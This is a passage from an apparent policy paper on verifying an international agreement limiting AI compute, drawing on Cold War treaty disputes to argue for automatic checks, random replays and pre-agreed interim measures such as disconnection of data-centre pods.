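Consultation has often been slow. In 1983, the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit the violation until 1989. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, several years of talks failed, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

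In those disputes, much of the American evidence came from intelligence that Washington could not fully share without exposing its methods. With jointly inspected taps, a failed check would come from equipment that both sides had examined, and both would hold the same hashes. They could at least start from the same facts, though they might still disagree about what those facts mean.

Automatic checks also mean that no government has to make the first accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a challenge inspection, but no member did so in its first 28 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have not invoked this right against a violator with a powerful ally, and therefore want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically. Random replays would do this for declared sites, and the first three steps of the procedure could follow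 without a political decision. A government would still have to make the accusation if it suspected a secret data centre.

Delay is more dangerous with AI than with radars, because a prover that prolongs a dispute for six years could train several generations of models. The agreement therefore needs interim measures that begin when a deadline passes, whatever the parties think of the evidence. These might be extra checks on the pod at first, then a lower data rate, and finally disconnection until the case is settled. Daley similarly wants the parties to define a significant breach and its consequences in advance.

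Interim measures also give the verifier a reason to invent disputes, since each one could idle some of its rival's chips. A limit on how many chips can be idle at once, perhaps 1% of a site, would reduce this temptation. But it would also let a prover keep 99% of a site running while disputing every case, so the limit should probably rise if unexplained failures accumulate. In a bilateral agreement nobody can overrule either party, and a state that rejects the findings can withdraw. The other state would then have to decide whether to resume the activities it had given up.
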